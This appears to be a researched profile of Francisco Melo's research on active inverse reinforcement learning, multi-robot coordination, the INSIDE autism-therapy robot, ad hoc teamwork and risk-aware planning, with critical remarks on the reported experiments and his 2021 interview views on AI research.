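In the experiments, the learner chose among 500 random candidate rewards, which always included the true one. Averaged over 200 trials, it needed only around 10 questions in a driving problem with 16,875 states, where a fast car has to avoid slower traffic, and around 20 in trap-world, a 900-cell maze with rooms that are hard to leave. Trap-world is much smaller, but its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. The authors suggest that many of the similarly sparse candidates led to nearly the same policy over large parts of the maze.

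These numbers do not test the bound, although they look far better than 99. The learner knew the exact error rate, so $\hat\nu = \nu$ and ε is 0. The bound then guarantees only that the probability of a mistake is at most 500. Knowing the error rate should not make learning harder, so this is a weakness of the proof, not the algorithm. A more serious limit on the experiments is that the right answer was always among the 500 candidates, which a real learner could not count on.

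Melo and Lopes compared GBS-IRL with two methods from 2011. In imitation query-by-committee (IQBC), from Judah, Fern and Dietterich, the candidates vote on the best action and the learner asks for a demonstration where the votes are most spread out. IQBC is very similar to GBS-IRL and performed about as well, but it fell behind as the number of actions grew. It counts disagreement over all the actions, while GBS-IRL looks for one action with strong support. Expected myopic gain (EMG), from Cohn, Durfee and Singh, calculates the learner's expected gain from each possible question. It was slightly less accurate on problems with ten states and took many times longer, so Melo and Lopes left it out of the larger tests.

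The expert can also answer with a reward instead of an action. On a 19×10 grid with a reward only at the goal, this worked poorly because nearly every answer was zero. With a reward redesigned to guide the learner along the way, learning was very fast even when the questions were random.

### Choosing demonstrations for the learner

Melo and Lopes later approached the problem from the side of a teacher who knows the reward function and looks for the shortest demonstration from which an IRL learner will recover the right policy. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2021), they asked whether one demonstration can teach a class of different learners. In general, this works only if the same policy is optimal for all of them.

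In one of their examples, a learner chooses between a reward of 1 per step, one move away, and a reward of 2 per step, two moves away. The first move towards the larger reward always works for one learner, but works for the other only with probability $p$. The second learner should try for the larger reward only if $p$ exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is two thirds when γ = 0.6. If $p$ is lower, teaching both learners the same choice would be wrong for one of them.

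They propose two algorithms. SplitTeach shows the class the examples that suit everyone, then gives each learner the rest individually. JointTeach gives everyone a single demonstration, chosen to keep their total loss small. In simulations, SplitTeach always taught the task perfectly and never took more effort than separate lessons. JointTeach took the least effort but sometimes left learners with a worse policy.

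Both algorithms require the teacher to know exactly how each learner works. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, drop this requirement. Their teacher picks a starting state, watches what the learner does from there and infers the learner's current policy. The teacher is therefore doing active IRL too, with the learner as its demonstrator.

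### What later researchers changed

The 2009 rule treats all uncertainty about the policy alike, whether or not resolving it would lead to better decisions. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states. In the first, the learner knows which action is best but not whether it is worth 5 or 7, while the alternative is worth 1. In the second, it does not know which action is best. They calculate an entropy of 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the learner asks about the first, which is less useful because it already knows the best action there.

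The example does not quite work against the rule as published. With the example's numbers, the expert takes the best action in the first state with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. Unless the 2009 algorithm used about 3,000 bins, it would put both values in the same bin and give that state an entropy of 0. But the objection is sound for noisier experts. If the trust parameter were ten times smaller, the probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.77, which would fall into different bins even if the algorithm used only ten.

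Under Brown, Cui and Niekum's risk-aware method of 2018, the learner asks about the state from which its current policy might lose the most, on a pessimistic estimate. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the loss may come from a later decision. Suppose a choice worth plus or minus 2 leads to another worth plus or minus 10, and the learner knows the right answer to neither. At γ = 0.9, a learner using the method asks about the first choice, which lowers the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second would lower it to 1. Even so, on 8×8 grids with random rewards, the risk-aware method did about as well as the new methods Bajgar and colleagues proposed, and better than the entropy rule.

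Other researchers changed what the learner knows or controls about the environment. The 2009 and 2013 algorithms require the learner to know the transition probabilities in advance. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) had the learner estimate them by exploring, while an expert annotates the states it visits. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the transition probabilities from a fixed set, for example by choosing the maze in which the expert demonstrates.

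Choosing between environments addresses the ambiguity that no number of questions in a single environment can remove, because two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one maze may produce different behaviour in another. With 100 random mazes to choose from, a learner that actively selected mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the reachable cells was better than the others. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them brought no benefit, much as on the 10×10 grid in 2009.

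#### Whole demonstrations and AI alignment

A driver would find it more natural to drive for a while than to label hundreds of separate snapshots. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose only where a demonstration starts. It picks the start with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward. An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues looked for states where the expert's actions were hard to predict, so it kept asking about a "jail" cell, where no action has any effect and the expert acts at random. The 2009 rule avoids this problem because every sampled reward function implies the same random policy there, so the entropy it computes is 0.

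The learner learned more from a whole demonstration than from a single answer. But it learned even more from as many answers about separately chosen states as the demonstration contained, so the better format depends on how much effort each takes the expert.

The later of the two 2025 papers adds a method that asks about whatever would best reveal whether the current policy is close to optimal. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations until the policy is probably good enough. The bound is very loose, exceeding 36 million for the nine rooms at 95% confidence. In their tests on a 10×10 grid, a variant of the method reached zero loss within 50 questions. They call their guarantee the first for active IRL with a noisy expert, but this overlooks the 2013 bound for GBS-IRL, which also allows for wrong answers. The 2013 bound concerns finding the right hypothesis,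 while theirs limits the loss from the learned policy.

Both 2025 papers present this work as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human preferences. They start from computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should be uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. IRL with a prior over reward functions fits this description closely. The argument for active queries is that human time is scarce and ordinary demonstrations may rarely include the dangerous situations where reliability matters most. So far, Bajgar and colleagues have tested the idea only with simulated experts on grids of at most 100 cells, and the learner was given the expert's noise level.

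## How do his agents work with other agents and people, and what has he said about AI?

An agent that shares its surroundings with others cannot choose well if it considers only its own task, as with the two robots that meet at a doorway in Melo's thesis. The whole team can be planned for as if it were one agent, whose state lists where everyone is and whose action lists what everyone does, but the number of state–action pairs grows very quickly with each added robot. One robot with 21 positions and four directions of movement has 84 pairs, two such robots have 7,056, and three have almost 600,000.

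Joint planning also assumes that every robot always knows where the others are, which in practice requires constant communication. Without that knowledge, planning over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

### Coordinating only near the doorway

In most buildings, robots get in each other's way in only a few places. Matthijs Spaan, then at ISR, and Melo based a model on this fact in *Interaction-Driven Markov Games for Decentralized Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty* (2008).

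Their running example is an H-shaped building with 21 positions, where two robots have to use the same doorway to reach their goals. Each robot has its own MDP, which rewards it for reaching its goal. A separate "interaction game" covers only the 49 joint states, out of 441, in which both robots are near the doorway. It penalises both robots if they are in the doorway together.

Each robot first computes $Q^*_k$, the optimal Q-function for its own task, as if it were alone. The planner also computes $Q^*_I$ for the interaction game, as if avoiding collisions were the only task. When both robots are near the doorway, they tell each other their positions and estimate the value of each joint action by adding the two:

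$$Q_k(x,a) \approx Q^*_k(x_k,a_k) + Q^*_I(x,a).$$

Here $x$ and $a$ are the joint state and joint action, and $x_k$ and $a_k$ are robot $k$'s parts of them. The robots then pick a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither robot would gain by changing only its own action. If there are several, the robots use a shared ordering to choose one, so they don't both stand waiting. Everywhere else, each robot ignores the other. The sum is only an approximation, because the best plan for a robot alone and the best plan for avoiding collisions may later require different actions.

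The largest test map, cmu, has 532 states per robot and three actions. A robot earns 10 for reaching its goal, and both robots lose 100 whenever they are in the same or neighbouring cells around a door. These are the average scores over 1,000 trials and the number of Q-values each method must compute.

| Method | Q-values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robots ignore each other | 3,192 | −3.16 |
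| Robots coordinate around doors | 36,312 | −2.21 |
| Robots also coordinate in adjacent cells | 44,358 | 5.81 |
| Joint planning with full information | 2,547,216 | 5.84 |

Spaan and Melo illustrate the savings with the 36,312 figure, but the robots in that version did little better than robots that ignored each other, because they began to coordinate only after entering the area where they could incur the penalty. Including the adjacent cells let the robots avoid meeting in that area, and they did nearly as well as under joint planning while using less than 2% as many Q-values.

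The drawback is that somebody has to mark the right cells by hand, and the result here depended on a margin of one cell. The robots also need perfect communication in those cells. Spaan and Melo suggested that agents might learn for themselves where to coordinate. Melo and Manuela Veloso continued this work at greater length in *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (2011).

### Project INSIDE

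Two robots can exchange positions and Q-functions, but a robot working with a child has to infer what the child is doing from cameras and other sensors. According to Paiva's *The INSIDE Project (2015-2019)*, Melo coordinated INSIDE, a project on robots in therapy for children with autism, from 2015 to 2019 under a partnership between Portugal and Carnegie Mellon. In his 2021 interview with INESC-ID, he called INSIDE his favourite project so far.

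*Project INSIDE* (Melo, Sardinha and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and its trials at Hospital Garcia de Orta in Almada, near Lisbon. Most earlier therapy robots were remotely controlled, behaved like simple toys, or followed a strict script with the child seated in front of them. The INSIDE team wanted a robot that could lead a session by itself while the child moved freely around the room.

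The robot, ASTRO, is a mobile platform with an animated face on a rotating head. It greets the child, asks for help finding eight hidden balls, and offers a puzzle with one piece missing, which the child has to ask for. The two also play a game where they take turns placing shapes. Some activities make use of the robot's limitations. ASTRO cannot move an obstacle out of its way or open the door at the end, so it has a real reason to ask for help. Many children with autism find it difficult to understand that someone else needs help.

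#### Perception and decisions

Four depth cameras on the walls and ceiling tracked the people in the room, and the software used body size to tell the child from the adults. The robot used a laser scanner to find its position on a map and detect obstacles. A radio-tag reader counted the balls in the robot's pouch, and a tablet supplied the state of the puzzle.

Speech was harder because the children said little and spoke too quietly for the microphones in the room or on the robot. So the therapist wore a microphone and repeated some of their answers, and the software checked the audio for keywords.

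Despite Melo's background in reinforcement learning, the team wrote the robot's decision rules by hand instead of using that method. The rules formed a finite-state machine, a set of situations with fixed rules for moving from one to the next. One layer chose the activity, and another chose the robot's behaviour within it. The team wanted fast responses and behaviour that matched the therapists' goals. Melo and colleagues note that a policy computed in advance from an MDP could have replaced the hand-written rules without changing the rest of the system.

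To find good rules, the team first had people control the robot from behind a one-way mirror, an approach known as "Wizard of Oz". In one early session, an operator typed "thank you" as a child was about to put a ball in the basket. The child dropped the ball, the robot thanked the child anyway, and the child laughed and said "no". The team soon replaced typed speech with recordings of a human voice, which the children also responded to better.

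A human operator notices much more than the robot can, so rules based on the operator's choices might depend on things the robot never detects. For this reason, the operator in the next stage saw only the robot's processed data, such as its estimate of the child's position, while a second person corrected errors in those data.

#### How autonomous was it, and did it help?

Five children took part in the first two studies and six others in the study with the restricted operator. The final study had 18 children and 121 sessions over four weeks, each with 15 to 25 minutes of interaction. Two operators watched every session. One corrected 2% of the therapist's keywords and 6% of the estimates of the child's position, mostly when the therapist crouched down and the software mistook her for the child. The other stepped in six times, when a delay in the tablet connection kept the robot from registering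 that the child had started the puzzle.

*INSIDE Project*, an article from the Institute for Systems and Robotics, describes the robot as "almost completely autonomous", which is more accurate than Melo and colleagues' description of it as fully autonomous. The operators seldom interfered, but the robot relied on a therapist to repeat what the child said. The therapist also dealt with anything unexpected, such as one child's question about whether the robot was from Star Wars.

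The study showed that the system could run for weeks in a real hospital. It did not test whether the therapy worked better with the robot, which Melo and colleagues leave outside the paper's scope. They explain that even a child's engagement is hard to measure. In the early studies, children who spent more time looking at the robot were often staring with their faces almost touching the robot's, so looking time was not a reliable sign of engagement. In the final study, four children wore a T-shirt with a heart sensor. Their heart rates were higher in the ball and obstacle games, but both games involve moving around, so the higher rates are weak evidence of how the children felt.

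### Joining a team of strangers

Unlike ASTRO, which knew which activity came next, an agent in ad hoc teamwork joins a team without prior coordination and may not even know what the team is trying to do. Computer scientist Peter Stone and colleagues introduced the term in 2010. In 2016, Melo and Alberto Sardinha divided the problem into three parts: identifying the task, identifying how the teammates behave, and planning how to help. On his website, Melo lists two projects on the subject funded by the US Air Force's research office, as well as the Portuguese-funded HOTSPOT.

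Much of this work was part of João Ribeiro's doctorate, which Melo and Sardinha supervised (he is not the Ribeiro who supervised Melo). In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that sees only part of the state of its surroundings and never sees its teammates' actions or any reward. The agent has a library of models. Each model $m_k$ combines one possible task with one way the teammates might behave, and comes with a policy computed in advance.

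The agent starts with a probability for each model. After taking action $a$ and observing $z$, it updates them:

$$p_{t+1}(m_k) \propto p_t(m_k) \sum_{x,y} O_k(z \mid y,a)\,P_k(y \mid x,a)\,b_k(x).$$

Here $b_k(x)$ is the probability of being in state $x$ if model $k$ is right, $P_k$ gives the chance of moving from $x$ to $y$, and $O_k$ gives the chance of observing $z$ in $y$. The teammates' behaviour is part of $P_k$, so the agent can learn about their actions from the effects. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of update, but with an expert's actions in place of observations.

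The agent acts before it is certain which model is correct. If one of two models has a probability of 0.75, the agent uses that model's policy with probability 0.75 and the other's with probability 0.25.

#### Did the inference help?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method, called ATPO, on 70 models from 11 domains. It scored between 84% and 99.7% on a scale where 0% is acting at random and 100% is an agent that sees everything and knows both the task and the teammate. They also tested an agent that had the same library but picked a model at random at every step. The table shows this second agent's rewards on the same scale for five of the domains.

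| Domain | ATPO | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, with task and teammate unknown | 89% | 21% |
| Open grid | 90% | 38% |
| Pentagon map | 93% | 72% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 84% | 87% |
| MIT map | 99.5% | 99.5% |

ATPO's high score on the MIT map is therefore no evidence that it can identify a task, since picking models at random did just as well. The same was true in Overcooked and on one other map. Better evidence comes from pursuit, where two agents must trap a moving prey, and from the open grid, where acting on the wrong model hurt performance. On average across the domains, the correct model became the most likely after about five steps and had a probability of around 90% after 20.

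The library has to include the right model, much as the list of candidate rewards had to include the right one in Melo and Lopes's 2013 experiments. It also has to be small enough to compute, since solving a single model took almost 12 hours on average on the largest map, which had 4,831 states. Performance on the grid fell slightly as the library grew from 2 to 32 models, but stayed above 70%.

Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues (2024), in *HOTSPOT*, applied the approach to a real robot that helped a person collect objects in an open lab space. The robot had to work out which task the person was doing. It could also ask the person how the task was going, and it took into account that it might have misunderstood the answer. Its language models were correct about 80% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the robot inferred and completed the task in close to the smallest possible number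 of steps, though again the task had to be one it already knew.

### Practice instead of hand-built models

*RecBayes* (2025), by Ribeiro, Oren, Spaan (by then at Delft University of Technology) and colleagues, removed the need to write down every state. The agent first uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy for each combination of known team and known task. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, then learns to identify the current combination from the agent's own actions and observations. The network's probabilities replace those from the Bayesian update, and the agent mixes its policies as before.

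This works in much larger problems. The tests used grids with up to 970,200 states, and the agent saw only the 5×5 area around itself. In one game, agents had to gather apples together, and in the other, surround prey. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the policies with two reinforcement learning methods and report near-optimal results in 10 of 12 cases with one and 11 of 12 with the other.

"Near-optimal" is generous, however. It means at least 0.90 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and one of the team's original members scores 1, and the random agent was extremely slow. In one version of the apple game on the larger grid, the new agent scored 0.94 even though it needed 34 steps and an original member needed about 9, because the random agent needed 412.

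Part of the gap came from the policies, since an agent trained with the same method and told the task in advance needed about 22 steps. The new agent did better when it knew the task but not the team's strategy. In the prey game on the larger grid, it then needed about 19 steps with the better of the two training methods, while an original team member needed 42.

The network recognised tasks faster than it recognised teams, yet the agent did worst when it had to identify the task. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the task does more harm than uncertainty about the team. In these games, the task determined the side from which each member had to approach the target.

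### When a good average is not enough

All these agents try to get the best result on average. That can be the wrong aim if a bad outcome is irreversible, and some aims are hard to express as a reward for each step. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by Melo's doctoral student Pedro Pinto Santos with Vital and colleagues, addresses both problems.

In their example, a robot should divide its time as evenly as possible among three rooms. No fixed reward for each room expresses this, because the value of visiting a room depends on how much time the robot has spent in the others. In a general-utility MDP, the objective can be any function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Here the robot minimizes the negative entropy of its visits, which is −0.69 if it splits its time evenly between two rooms and −1.10 if it splits it evenly among all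 three.

The complication is that the robot may break down on its way to the third room. To account for this, Santos and colleagues replace the average of the objective $z$ with the entropic risk measure,

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta z}\bigr],$$

which gives bad outcomes more weight as β increases. Suppose that only the first trip to the third room is dangerous, that it destroys the robot 10% of the time, and that a destroyed robot scores 0. The average for trying is then −0.99, better than the safe −0.69. At β = 2, trying still wins, with −0.80. At β = 5 it comes to only −0.45, so the robot should stay with the two safe rooms.

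A good policy for such a problem generally needs a record of where the agent has been. Santos and colleagues therefore add this record to the state and plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. They prove that this method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. In their experiments, it produced a range of attitudes to risk in exploration, imitation, ordinary MDPs and problems with several objectives.

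### Melo on AI research

In the 2021 interview with INESC-ID, Melo discussed the difficulties of research in machine learning under three headings: scientific, ethical and methodological.

His scientific concern was that current methods need "absurd amounts of data and computation", and he wanted research to reduce those demands. He also said that the biggest successes rely on complex models that are hard to interpret, which creates problems such as a lack of trust.

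The ethical problem he raised was bias. Algorithms that learn from large amounts of human data tend to reproduce the discrimination in that data, and he considered research on reducing this effect very relevant.

On methodology, he talked about unequal access to computing power. Institutions with smaller budgets struggle to compete with large institutions and companies, so they have to look for niches where computing power matters less. This inequality also makes published results harder to check, because researchers with less computing power often cannot reproduce them.
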